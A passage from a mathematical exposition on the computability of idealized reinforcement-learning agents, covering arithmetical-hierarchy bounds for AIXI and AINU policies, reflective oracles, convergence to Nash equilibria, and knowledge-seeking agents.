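| AIXI | iterative | finite lifetime | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
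| AIXI | recursive | either | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |

All the upper bounds follow from the levels of the value functions and the two theorems above. AIMU's value is estimable if the discount function is computable. The recursive value is Δ2. The discounted iterative value is Π2-computable, and therefore Δ3-computable. If the agent takes a finite lifetime as an input and the calculation stops at the end of that lifetime, the iterative value is Δ2.

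The lower bounds are narrower. Those for AINU hold for at least one environment, and those for AIXI hold for at least one universal machine. Leike and Hutter list no lower bound for AIMU, but the environment in which a program outputs the worse action is a measure, so AIMU is not always computable.

Leike and Hutter compare these results with planning in simpler environments. In a Markov decision process, where the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. If the agent sees only part of the state, planning is already undecidable. Semicomputable environments are more general than both.

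### No computable policy is optimal for AIXI

One lower bound holds for every universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove it by constructing an environment in which a given policy earns no reward. Suppose a computable policy π were optimal for ξ. Let μ be the environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as π would, and reward 1 at every step from the first deviation onward. Since π is computable, μ is too, so it has some weight w > 0 in the mixture ξ.

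Let π act in μ, and let h_t be the history after t steps, in which every reward is 0. The probabilities ξ(h_t) never increase with t and never fall below w, so they converge to some c > 0. Given h_t, the mixture therefore assigns probability c/ξ(h_t) to the case where π goes on receiving 0 forever. Even if every other case paid the maximum, the value of π after h_t would be at most

1 − c/ξ(h_t),

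which goes to 0 as t grows.

Suppose the agent deviates from π after h_t. The share of ξ(h_t) that comes from μ is w/ξ(h_t), which is at least w, and μ gives reward 1 forever after the deviation. Deviating is therefore worth at least w. For large t this is more than the value of π, so π is not optimal.

The argument uses the optimality of π only in the last step, so it shows that every computable policy eventually falls short of the best value by almost w. But w depends on the policy and can be tiny if the program for μ is long, so for a fixed ε, the argument does not rule out a computable ε-optimal policy.

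AIXI can be uncomputable even if its behaviour in some environments is simple, because a policy covers all histories. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's thesis, describes "dogmatic" priors, under which AIXI follows a chosen computable policy as long as that policy's expected reward stays above a fixed threshold. The environment μ is consistent with this result because it drives the expected reward of π to 0, where AIXI need no longer follow the policy under the prior.

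### Iterative AINU can be Σ3-hard

To show that discounted iterative AINU can be Σ3-hard, Leike and Hutter use a mixture of environments with a hidden number. Let A be any Σ3 set, with

n ∈ A ⇔ ∃i ∀t ∃k S(n, i, t, k)

for a computable relation S. The environment picks n with probability 2^(−n−1) and announces it by n ones and a zero in the observations, with reward 0 throughout. It also draws a number i with probability 2^(−i−1) and keeps it hidden. The agent then chooses:

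- After α, every reward is 0.
- After β, the environment searches for a k with S(n, i, 0, k), then for a k with S(n, i, 1, k), and so on. It pays 1 each time it finds one, and if a search never ends, the next percept never arrives.

For a given i, the iterative value of β is 1 if every search succeeds and 0 if one of them fails. So the value of β, averaged over i, is positive exactly when some i makes every search succeed, that is, when n is in A. The value of α is always 0, so an agent that prefers α in ties picks β exactly when n is in A. Mapping n to the pair (history that announces n, β) therefore translates A into the policy, so the policy is Σ3-hard.

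In the printed version, the environment's searches start before the agent chooses, so the probability of the announcement depends on a later action. A chronological environment does not allow this. Here, the searches start after the choice, which fixes the problem.

The result depends on the iterative value. Under the recursive value, β is already better than α if the first search succeeds for some i, which is only a Σ1 condition.

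It also depends on the tie-breaking rule, since β is never worse than α in this environment, so always picking β is optimal. We can again remove this dependence with a program that outputs an action, this time a program e with oracle 0″. By Post's theorem, "e halts on its own code and outputs α" is a Σ3 condition, as is the same statement for β. We use the searches to give each action a positive value exactly when e outputs the other one. If an optimal policy were computable from 0″, a program with that oracle could output the action the policy chooses. That action would then have value 0 and the other a positive value, so the policy would not be optimal. Therefore no optimal policy is Δ3 in this environment, however the agent breaks ties.

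### Recursive AINU can be Π2-hard

For the recursive value, let A be any Π2 set, with n ∈ A ⇔ ∀i ∃k S(n, i, k). The environment announces n and draws a hidden i as before. This time β pays 1 forever. After α, the environment searches for a k with S(n, i, k) and pays 1 forever once it finds one. If there is no such k, no further percept arrives. The value of α is therefore

∑ 2^(−i−1) over all i for which such a k exists.

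This sum equals 1, the value of β, exactly when n is in A. An agent that breaks ties in favor of α picks α if n is in A and β otherwise, so its policy is Π2-hard.

If A is TOT, the set of programs that halt on every input, the hidden number is an input on which the environment runs the announced program. Suppose the program halts on every input except 20. Then α is worth 1 − 2⁻²¹, and an exactly optimal agent has to pick β, even though picking α would lose less than one two-millionth. An ε-optimal agent can ignore this loss unless ε is smaller than it.

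Always picking β is optimal in this environment too, so ruling out a Δ2 policy under every tie-breaking rule requires a different environment. Let e be a program with oracle 0′. "Program e halts on its own code and outputs α" is now a Σ2 condition, so it has the form ∃i ∀k R(e, i, k). After α, the new environment searches for a k such that R(e, i, k) fails for the hidden i, and gives reward 1 forever once it finds one. Then α is worth less than 1 exactly when e outputs α. After β, the environment does the same with the corresponding condition for β. The action that e outputs is again the worse one, so no policy computable from 0′ can be optimal.

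### ε-optimal AIXI

The hard ties in these environments disappear if the agent tolerates a small loss. To prove a lower bound for ε-optimal policies, we need an environment in which a wrong choice always loses more than a fixed amount of value. AIXI also considers all other environments, so this one must have a large weight.

Leike and Hutter achieve both by changing the universal mixture. Let A be a Σ1 set, with n ∈ A ⇔ ∃k S(n, k). Let ν agree with ξ until the first observation of 0. If there were n ones before it, the next action decides all later rewards in ν. Action α pays 1/2 forever. Action β pays 1 forever if the environment finds a k with S(n, k), and otherwise no further percept arrives. The new mixture is

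ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ.

It still gives every lower semicomputable environment a positive weight, so it is again a universal mixture.

Up to the deciding action, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every history, so the agent learns nothing about which of them it is in. Their weights keep the ratio 4 to 1, which means 4/5 for ν and 1/5 for ξ. We don't know the values of α and β in ξ, but they lie between 0 and 1, so they can change the values in ξ′ by at most 1/5:

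| | Value of α in ξ′ | Value of β in ξ′ |
|---|---|---|
| n is in A | at most 3/5 | at least 4/5 |
| n is not in A | at least 2/5 | at most 1/5 |

In both cases, the right action is better by at least 1/5. (Leike and Hutter use the weights 1/2 and 1/8 without rescaling them, and get a gap of 1/8.) So for ε = 1/9, every ε-optimal policy picks β exactly when n is in A, which makes the policy Σ1-hard. This result doesn't depend on the tie-breaking rule.

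A stronger version of this result holds for the iterative value. Let A be a Π2 set with n ∈ A ⇔ ∀t ∃k S(n, t, k). After β, let ν search for a k satisfying S(n, t, k) for t = 0, 1, 2, … in turn and give reward 1 after each success. The iterative value of β in ν is 1 if all the searches succeed and 0 if one fails. The gap is again at least 1/5, so for this universal mixture every 1/9-optimal iterative AIXI policy is Π2-hard and therefore not limit computable.

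### Is AIXI limit computable?

Leike and Hutter state in the abstract of the 2015 paper, and again in the journal version, that AIXI is not limit computable. In the table, the only lower bounds that rule out Δ2 for AIXI are for the iterative value with discounting, and the proof of those bounds uses the special mixture above. But in the journal version, Leike and Hutter use the recursive value as the standard definition and call it "arguably the correct one". They list AIXI with this value as Δ3 and Σ1-hard, which leaves open whether it is limit computable.

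Leike and Hutter justify the claim by noting that two actions may have the same value and that such a tie is hard to detect. This explains why their method gives no limit-computable policy, but proving that none exists requires a universal mixture in which hard-to-detect ties actually occur. They construct such ties only for AINU. In AIXI's mixture, every other environment also contributes to the values of the two actions and could break the tie.

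In their later paper, Wyeth and Hutter do not add a bound for exactly optimal policies. Their value function is lower semicomputable in some cases, but this would not make the choice easier in general. If V(hα) and V(hβ) are both lower semicomputable, then

V(hα) > V(hβ) ⇔ ∃q (V(hα) > q and V(hβ) ≤ q),

where the first condition is Σ1 and the second is Π1. The comparison is therefore Σ2, as it is for limit-computable values, and exact choice is still only guaranteed to be Δ3.

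The gap does close for a suitably chosen universal machine, by the same kind of symmetry that Leike and Hutter use for the measure mixture M̄, except that we swap α and β instead of 0s and 1s. For a history h, let h* be the same history with the other action in the place directly after the first observation of 0. If h has no action there yet, h* is h. Define

ξ_s(h) = ½ξ(h) + ½ξ(h*).

This is a lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure, and it is again a universal mixture because it contains ξ with weight 1/2. The action directly after the first 0 does not affect ξ_s, so α and β have exactly the same value there.

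Let ν be one of the environments that make recursive AINU hard, and let the agent maximize value in ½ν + ½ξ_s. After the deciding action, the rewards in ν do not depend on what the agent does. The best plan for the mixture is therefore the best plan for ξ_s, and the contributions of ν and ξ_s add up. The contribution of ξ_s is the same for α and β, so it cancels when we compare them. So α and β have the same order in the mixture as in ν, including ties.

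All the lower bounds for exactly optimal AINU therefore carry over to AIXI for some universal mixture. Recursive AIXI can be Π2-hard if the agent prefers α in ties, and discounted iterative AIXI can be Σ3-hard. The environment in which a program with oracle 0′ names the worse action gives a universal mixture for which no optimal policy for recursive AIXI is limit computable, however ties are broken. For an arbitrary universal machine, the proof that AIXI is not computable still applies, but it is open whether recursive AIXI can be limit computable, because nothing guarantees that the values of two actions are ever close enough where the proof needs them to be.

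### Which agent meets Leike and Hutter's standard?

Leike and Hutter require a perfect agent to be limit computable. Exactly optimal recursive AIXI is not limit computable for the mixture with swapped actions, but an ε-optimal version is for every universal machine and every ε > 0. Leike and Hutter therefore regard their goal as achieved.

For some universal machines, however, no program can compute an ε-optimal policy, so an ordinary machine can only approach one in the limit. This standard is a weak guide to practice because it doesn't bound how long the first useful answer takes.

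*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* offers a second candidate, because AIXI may explore too little to overcome a bad prior, and better computability does not solve that problem. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp maximizes expected reward under the universal mixture but switches to exploration whenever it expects to gain enough information. If its planning horizon grows slowly enough, it is *weakly asymptotically optimal* in every computable environment, which means that the average gap between its value and the best possible value goes to 0. BayesExp is Δ3, but Leike replaces its exactly optimal plans with near-optimal ones to get a limit-computable agent with the same guarantee.

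This agent still has to decide when to explore. In the thesis, it explores when the expected information gain exceeds a threshold ε_t. The information gain is limit computable, but it may equal the threshold, so the exact test is only Σ2 in general. As with actions, the agent can use an approximation instead. It can estimate the gain with an error below ε_t/4 and explore if the estimate exceeds 3ε_t/4. It then explores only if the gain is above ε_t/2, and always explores if the gain is at least ε_t. This should change only constants in the proof of asymptotic optimality.

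## What level does a reflective oracle query have?

A *reflective oracle* answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that may themselves use the oracle. No reflective oracle is computable, but some are Δ2, so an ordinary machine can approximate their answers in the limit. Others lie above every level of the hierarchy.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced these oracles for agents that have to predict each other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other, whichever one loses would have predicted the loss and chosen differently. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, both run forever. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it can predict ordinary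 machines but not machines that also have a halting oracle.

### Why no oracle can answer exactly

A *probabilistic oracle machine* T can toss coins and query an oracle O. We write P(T(x) = 1) for the probability that T, using O, halts on input x with output 1. A query is a triple (T, x, p), where p is a rational number between 0 and 1, and stands for the question "does T, using O, output 1 on x with probability above p?" The oracle may answer at random, and repeated queries get independent answers. Let O(T, x, p) be the probability that it answers 1, meaning "yes". For machines without input, we write O(T, p).

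Suppose a deterministic oracle O answered every query correctly. The condition P(T(x) = 1) > p is Σ1 relative to O, since it holds exactly when some finite set of halting runs with output 1 has total probability above p. It is also as hard as any condition that is Σ1 relative to O. For an oracle program e, let T run e on e's own code and output 1 if e halts. T outputs 1 with probability 1 or 0, so the query with p = 1/2 decides whether e halts on its own code. O would therefore compute its own jump, which no oracle can do.

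A stronger oracle has the same problem, since it cannot compute its own jump. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same regress for prediction. For any deterministic oracle A, an optimal predictor for the semimeasures that are lower semicomputable with A has conditional probabilities that A cannot compute. A′ can compute them, but it cannot compute those of an optimal predictor for the larger class of semimeasures that are lower semicomputable with A′.

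### Where the oracle need not be exact

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call O reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every query:

- if P(T(x) = 1) > p, then O(T, x, p) = 1;
- if P(T(x) = 0) > 1 − p, then O(T, x, p) = 0.

In all other cases the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for p < 0.3 and 0 for p > 0.5, and for p from 0.3 to 0.5 it may answer 1 with any probability. If T always halts with output 0 or 1, the oracle has this choice only when p is exactly P(T(x) = 1).

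The freedom at the threshold lets the oracle handle a machine that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Let L be a machine that queries (L, 1/2) and outputs 0 if the answer is 1, and 1 if the answer is 0. L can refer to its own code by Kleene's recursion theorem. Let r = O(L, 1/2) be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If r < 1/2, L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so r must be 1.
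- If r > 1/2, L outputs 0 with probability above 1/2, so r must be 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so every reflective oracle has r = 1/2. L then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, which equals the threshold, so the oracle may answer at random. If L used the threshold 0.3 instead, the same argument would give r = 0.7.

Random answers at the threshold do not prevent every contradiction. Suppose a machine R queries (R, 1/2) repeatedly until it gets the answer 0, and then outputs 1. Let r = O(R, 1/2) be the probability that the oracle answers 1. If r < 1, R eventually gets a 0 with probability 1 and outputs 1, so r should be 1. But if r = 1, R never outputs anything, so an exact oracle would have to answer 0. Reflective oracles avoid this contradiction because their definition allows the probability of running forever to count toward either output. So r = 1 is allowed, and it is the only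 consistent value.

### Existence by fixed point

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist by treating both the oracle's answers and the machines' outputs as unknowns. Assign to each machine M, together with the contents of its tapes, a number v(M) between 0 and 1, and assign to each query an answer probability. These numbers should satisfy the following equations:

- If M halts with output 1 or 0, v(M) is that output.
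- If M's next step leads to N, v(M) = v(N).
- If M tosses a coin or queries the oracle, v(M) is the average of v over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
- The answer probability for (M, p) is 1 if v(M) > p and 0 if v(M) < p. If v(M) = p, it can be anything.

Inserting any assignment into the right-hand sides gives a nonempty, convex set of possible new assignments, and the rule that produces this set preserves limits. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives an assignment that belongs to its own set and so satisfies all the equations.

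By induction on t, v(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within t steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within t steps. The answers therefore form a reflective oracle.

The proof uses both kinds of freedom. As v(M) rises past p, the answer probability has to jump from 0 to 1, and limits are preserved only because every value in between is allowed when v(M) = p. For a machine that runs in a loop, the equations only require v to be the same at every step of the loop, so any constant value satisfies them.

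### A limit-computable reflective oracle

The fixed-point theorem doesn't show how to find the oracle or what level it has. Leike and colleagues build a reflective oracle in the limit by searching through finite approximations. Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a computable list of all queries. A *k-partial oracle* assigns to each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.

1. Run a machine with a k-partial oracle for at most k steps. If it makes one of the first k queries and the assigned probability is a, answer 1 with probability a − 2⁻ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − a − 2⁻ᵏ, replacing negative numbers by 0. In the remaining cases, and on all later queries, stop without output. This gives cautious estimates of the machine's output probabilities.
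2. Check the reflection conditions for the first k queries, using the cautious estimates instead of the true probabilities. The check is a finite computation, because each machine runs for at most k steps and tosses at most k coins.
3. If the partial oracle passes, look for a (k+1)-partial oracle that also passes and changes each earlier answer by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. There are only finitely many candidates.
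4. If there is none, go back and try the next candidate at an earlier level.

Suppose the machine L contradicts the oracle's prediction, and the oracle assigns probability a to L's query. Once k is large enough for L to finish, the cautious estimate that L outputs 1 is 1 − a − 2⁻ᵏ. If a < 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ, the estimate is above 1/2 and the check requires a = 1, so the partial oracle fails. It also fails if a > 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. At k = 10, the only values left for a are 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024.

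The search can always continue from some partial oracle at every level, because a reflective oracle exists. If we round its answers to the nearest multiples of 2⁻ᵏ for each k, we get partial oracles that pass every check, and each one is a permitted extension of the one before. (This part of the proof still relies on the fixed-point theorem.) Each level has finitely many candidates, so the search goes back to it only finitely often. The choice at level k therefore settles. After that, the answers at level k can change by at most

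2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᵏ⁻² + … = 2⁻ᵏ,

so they converge.

The limit O is reflective. As k grows, the cautious estimates never fall, and they converge to the true output probabilities with O. If P(T(x) = 1) > p, the estimate exceeds p from some level on, and from then on the check requires the answer 1. The same reasoning works for output 0. (The 2016 paper subtracts only 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ in step 1, which is too little for the estimates never to fall. Wyeth and colleagues subtract 2⁻ᵏ.)

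A partial oracle can be extended forever if and only if, for every m, there is a chain of permitted extensions down to level m. For each m this is a finite check, so the condition is Π1. A machine with oracle 0′ can therefore avoid every dead end, while an ordinary machine has to reach them and backtrack. The answers are thus computable from 0′ and, by the limit lemma, limit computable.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to machines with more than two possible outputs, so each query also names an output symbol. The answers for different symbols could conflict. For a machine that never halts, for example, the oracle could treat each of three symbols as having probability 1/2. They therefore require each symbol to have a number q such that the oracle answers 1 for thresholds below q and 0 for thresholds above it, and these numbers must add up to 1. For each machine and input, the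 finite check now also verifies that the symbols' highest thresholds with answer 1 add up to at most 1, and that their lowest thresholds with answer 0 add up to at least 1. The rest of the search is unchanged.

### No reflective oracle is computable

Suppose an ordinary machine could estimate O(T, x, p) to any precision. Let D be the program that estimates O(D, 1/2) with an error below 1/3, then outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. D is deterministic and always halts, so it outputs either 0 or 1. If it outputs 1, then O(D, 1/2) = 1, so the estimate is above 2/3 and D outputs 0. If it outputs 0, then O(D, 1/2) = 0, so the estimate is below 1/3 and D outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no reflective oracle is computable.

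L is harmless because it receives a random answer, so its output is random too. D instead computes the probability of the answer, so its output isn't random.

A reflective oracle gives a machine information that it couldn't compute on its own. Let T be a machine that, on input e, runs program e on its own code and copies the output. If we query (T, e, 1/2) once for every e, the set S of all e that get the answer 1 contains every program that outputs 1 on its own code and none that outputs 0. No computable set has this property, because a program d could check whether d is in the set and output 0 if it is and 1 if it isn't. But membership in S doesn't show whether a program halts, since a program that runs forever may or may not be in S.

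### Can it decide halting?

Leike and colleagues conclude that reflective oracles are not halting oracles, which is correct for limit-computable reflective oracles. Suppose O is such an oracle, with computable approximations g(q, s) that converge to O(q). Suppose also that some machine H using O decides halting, meaning that on input e it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if program e halts, and 0 with probability above 1/2 if it doesn't. By the reflection conditions, O then answers the query (H, e, 1/2) correctly with certainty.

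We can now build a program D like the one above. Let q be the query (D, 1/2). For s = 0, 1, 2, …, D uses H to check whether a search for a later approximation that differs from g(q, s) by more than 1/6 would halt. D stops at the first s for which the search would not halt, where g(q, s) is within 1/6 of O(q). It then outputs 0 if g(q, s) is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Every answer D receives is certain, so its output is not random, and we get the same contradiction as before.

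(As printed, the corollary in the 2016 paper requires only that H output 1 with probability below 1/2 when e doesn't halt. A machine that simply runs e and outputs 1 if it halts meets this requirement. The proof needs H to output 0 with probability above 1/2.)

The conclusion does not hold for every reflective oracle. Let N be a machine that never halts on any input. The reflection conditions do not constrain the oracle's answers about N, so for any set B an oracle may answer (N, x, p) with 1 if x is in B and with 0 if it isn't. Wyeth and colleagues show that we can fix these answers first and then choose the rest so that the whole oracle is reflective. A machine with this oracle can decide B by querying (N, x, 1/2).

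| Choice of B | Level of the oracle | Do machines with this oracle decide halting? |
|---|---|---|
| halting set K | not Δ2 | yes |
| true sentences of arithmetic | above every level | yes |

So some, but not all, reflective oracles are Δ2. The claim that reflective oracles cannot decide halting is true if it means that no single machine can do so with every reflective oracle, because such a machine would also have to work with a limit-computable one.

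A more careful search gives a reflective oracle whose jump is computable from 0′, which is a stronger property than being Δ2. The *low basis theorem* of Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare says that every infinite computable tree with computably bounded branching has an infinite branch with this property. The permitted chains of partial oracles form such a tree. To find the branch, a machine with oracle 0′ goes through all oracle programs e. For each e, it checks whether infinitely many of the remaining chains are too short to make e halt. If so, it keeps only those chains, and e will never halt with the final branch as its oracle. If not, e halts with every remaining infinite branch as its oracle.

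For the resulting reflective oracle, the exact question "is P(T(x) = 1) > p?" is c.e. in the branch, so 0′ decides it and the question is Δ2. A machine with the reflective oracle still can't answer it in general. For an arbitrary limit-computable reflective oracle, counting quantifiers guarantees only that the question is Σ2.

### What can a machine with the oracle compute?

Let O be reflective in the sense of Wyeth and colleagues, so that for every T and x there is a number q at which the answers change from 1 to 0. A machine with the oracle can find q to any precision by binary search. We can read q as the probability that T's next output is 1 and 1 − q as the probability that it is 0, so the probabilities add up to 1 even if T may run forever. Every probabilistic oracle machine therefore yields a measure, which Wyeth and colleagues call its *completion*.

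For a fixed O, the completions include every estimable measure. If O is limit computable, every completion has limit-computable conditional probabilities. This upper bound can fail for other reflective oracles, because B can be any set. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether there is a non-estimable measure that is a completion for every reflective oracle.

The completions stop the regress for predictors because one of them, the measure ξᴼ, dominates all the others in the sense that Solomonoff's prior M dominates the lower semicomputable semimeasures. Constructing ξᴼ is difficult because conditional probabilities involve division, which generally does not preserve lower semicomputability. Wyeth and colleagues write a machine that refers to its own code and gets the denominator by querying the oracle about its own completion. The oracle can estimate that denominator, so a machine with access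 to O can still approximate the quotient from below.

With a limit-computable O, the conditional probabilities of ξᴼ are Δ2, like those of M. But a machine with oracle O can use ξᴼ's forecasts to define new hypotheses, and ξᴼ dominates these too. Kusum uses this to show that ξᴼ learns partial patterns. Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. Let ν predict the even bits by this rule and copy ξᴼ's forecasts for the odd bits. Then ξᴼ dominates ν with some constant w > 0. The two differ only on the even bits, where ν gives the correct bit probability 1, so the product of ξᴼ's probabilities for the correct even bits never falls below w. These probabilities therefore converge to 1.

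This argument fails for M, because a predictor that copies M's forecasts is only limit computable and M need not dominate it. Kusum cites a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that M can fail to learn this rule, although M_norm learns it. Kusum also constructs an optimal predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every measure in the class, but leaves open whether ξᴼ has this property.

### Why ties no longer cost a level

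Let ν be an environment that is the completion of an oracle machine, with actions α and β. ν always produces a percept, so the iterative and recursive values agree. If the discount function and its sums Γ_t are computable, a machine with oracle O can estimate the value by planning far enough ahead. Comparing the estimated values of two actions normally requires another oracle to handle an exact tie.

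Leike and colleagues replace the comparison with a single query. Let T, on input h, output 1 with probability

(V(hα) − V(hβ) + 1)/2

and 0 otherwise. The policy queries (T, h, 1/2) and takes α if the answer is 1 and β if it is 0. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.6, T outputs 1 with probability 0.55, and the policy takes α with certainty. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are optimal. So the policy is optimal after every history, and it doesn't need to detect ties.

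The earlier proof that no optimal policy is computable used an environment in which a program d outputs the policy's action, which makes that action worse. With a reflective oracle, the policy can be random. Suppose it takes α with probability r. Then d, which runs the same policy with fresh oracle answers, also outputs α with probability r. If r is above 1/2, α is worth less than β, so an optimal policy would never take α. If r is below 1/2, an optimal policy would always take α. The only consistent value is r = 1/2, as for the machine L.

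Leike and colleagues note that deterministic optimal policies always exist but that typically no machine with the reflective oracle can compute them. If O is limit computable, a machine with oracle 0′ can compute one. It estimates the probability that the random policy takes α, with an error below 1/4, and picks α if the estimate is at least 1/2 and β otherwise. The action it picks has positive probability under the random policy, so that action is optimal. Some deterministic optimal policy is therefore Δ2, whereas a limit-computable value function alone guarantees only Δ3.

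This is consistent with the existence of environments in which no Δ2 policy is optimal for recursive AINU, because those environments stop sending percepts when a search never ends. The class of completions contains only modified versions of them, in which percepts keep arriving and the oracle determines their probabilities, so the lower level comes partly from changing the environments. Filling in the missing probability this way differs from treating it as a chance of death or as ignorance with the worst outcome assumed.

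### Agents that learn to play against each other

A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues show that if every player uses one oracle query to choose between two actions, as above, the resulting strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle satisfies the reflection conditions for these queries. In matching pennies, both players must choose heads with probability 1/2. If a game has several equilibria, each arises from some reflective oracle, so the conditions alone don't determine which one is played.

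These players already have full descriptions of each other's programs. If they have to learn each other's strategies instead, each player needs a prior that gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability, or "grain of truth". Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players with such priors in a known repeated game eventually play approximately like a Nash equilibrium. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Small classes often don't contain these best responses. Leike and colleagues consider strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperate up to some fixed time or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. This class contains its own best responses, but it no longer does after adding the strategy that copies the other player's last action.

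The strategies that machines with a fixed reflective oracle can compute form such a class. They include every computable strategy, a mixture that dominates the whole class, and an optimal response to that mixture. Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper did not fully prove Kalai and Lehrer's version of the result, and they supply a proof.

John Nachbar proved that certain natural conditions on a class of strategies cannot all hold. One condition is that for every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability. The reflective class violates this condition. If T₁, T₂, … is a list of all oracle machines, a counterexample is the strategy that, at step t, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for T_t. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some T_t on the list, so at step t it takes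 an action to which the counterexample gives probability 0.

Bayesian players with a grain of truth can still fail to reach an equilibrium if they don't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe a repeated game of matching pennies in which one player repeats the sequence α, α, β forever and the other always plays α. The first player wins two thirds of the time. The second could win every round by playing the opposite of the repeated sequence, but a dogmatic prior can make both players expect a terrible outcome from deviating, so neither explores.

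*Thompson sampling* explores more. The player draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows an optimal policy for that environment for some time, and then draws again. Wyeth and colleagues prove that such strategies are computable with the reflective oracle if the prior weights add up to 1 and a machine with the oracle can estimate them. Choosing a limit-computable oracle gives their main result. There are limit-computable strategies π₁, …, πₙ such that, in every computable n-player game and for every ε > 0, the probability that player i's strategy is within ε of the best possible response converges to 1 for each i. When every player's strategy is within ε of the best possible response, the players are in an *ε-Nash equilibrium*.

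The guarantee covers only the histories that the players reach, since they cannot learn what would have happened elsewhere. The proof also requires all players to use the same reflective oracle. Different reflective oracles can complete the same machine in different ways, and Wyeth and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify assuming that independent players would share one.

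## How would you classify a definition that comes without a level?

When a definition comes without a level, we can classify it by starting from the parts whose levels we know. Knowledge-seeking agents are a good first exercise because we can check our result against the levels Leike and Hutter published. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is harder to classify, and its level depends on details that are easy to overlook.

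### Agents that seek knowledge

Laurent Orseau's *knowledge-seeking agents* ignore rewards and choose actions for what they reveal. Let h be a history of length t − 1 and let m be the last step the agent cares about, which a machine can compute from t. For each possible sequence x of percepts from step t to step m, let p(x) be its conditional probability after h under policy π. The agent calculates p with ξ_norm, the universal mixture ξ after Solomonoff normalization. An *entropy-seeking* agent maximizes

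V_H = −∑ₓ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which is large if the agent cannot predict its percepts. An *information-seeking* agent maximizes

V_I = ∑_ν [w_ν ν(h)/ξ_norm(h)] ∑ₓ ν(x | h) log₂ (ν(x | h)/p(x)),

which is large if the percepts will help to tell the possible environments apart.

Suppose action α shows the results of two fair coin tosses, while action β reveals which of two equally likely environments is true. The entropy is 2 bits for α and 1 bit for β, so an entropy-seeking agent chooses α. The information gain is 0 bits for α and 1 bit for β, so an information-seeking agent chooses β.

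Both definitions use ξ_norm because the probabilities ξ assigns to the next percept can sum to less than 1. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely environments. After action α, one environment returns 0 and the other returns 1, each with probability 0.1. After β, both return 0 with probability 0.5. Otherwise, no percept arrives. Without normalization, the entropy formula gives 0.432 for α and 0.5 for β, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing. With normalization, α is worth 1 bit and β is worth 0.

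### Deriving their levels

For the entropy-seeking agent, we start with ξ, which is Σ1, and work outward:

1. Normalization divides by positive sums of values of ξ, so ξ_norm and its conditional probabilities are Δ2.
2. Since p(x) is positive, its logarithm is Δ2, and so is p(x) log₂ p(x).
3. There are finitely many sequences x up to step m, so their sum is Δ2.
4. Only finitely many plans differ before step m, so the maximum over all plans is Δ2.

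Normalization doesn't worsen the guaranteed classification here. Even with ξ in place of ξ_norm, the value would only be guaranteed to be Δ2, because −p log₂ p rises and then falls as p grows, so lower bounds on p don't give lower bounds on the entropy.

For the information-seeking agent, the sum over ν is infinite. Leike and Hutter justify the level Δ2 with their lemma on sums, products, quotients and logarithms, but this lemma covers only finitely many operations. The terms can also be negative, so we cannot treat the sum as the supremum of its partial sums, and a general limit of Δ2 terms is only guaranteed to be Δ3.

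We can close this gap by bounding the tail of the sum. Since −p log₂ p is always below 0.54, the contribution of an environment ν to V_I has absolute value at most w_ν · C, where

C = (1/ξ_norm(h)) ∑ₓ (0.54 + log₂ (1/p(x))).

A machine with oracle 0′ can estimate C. It can also estimate the total weight of all environments, because this total is lower semicomputable. It can therefore find a finite list of environments such that all the others together change V_I by less than a given ε, which leaves a finite sum to estimate. The machine never has to decide whether ν(h) is exactly 0, because the terms of an environment go to 0 as ν(h) does. Hence V_I is Δ2.

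The two theorems on choosing actions now apply, so there is an optimal policy that is Δ3 and, for every ε > 0, an ε-optimal policy that is Δ2. Leike and Hutter state these levels for both kinds of agent. They leave open whether the Δ3 bound can be lowered, but expect that it cannot. If m changes as t grows, the best plan can change from one step to the next, so "optimal" then has to mean that each action begins a best plan, as with iterative agents.

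The finite horizon matters for this result. If we define the infinite-horizon value as a limit over longer and longer finite horizons, the values need not increase with the horizon. A limit of Δ2 values is only guaranteed to be Δ3, so the two theorems then give only Δ4 for optimal policies and Δ3 for ε-optimal ones. Some versions of discounting avoid the extra level. If an entropy-seeking agent discounts the expected entropy of each percept separately, no percept contributes more than the logarithm of the number of possible percepts. A machine with oracle 0′ can then stop at a step after which the remaining discount is negligible, so the value is Δ2 again.

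### A limit-computable BayesExp

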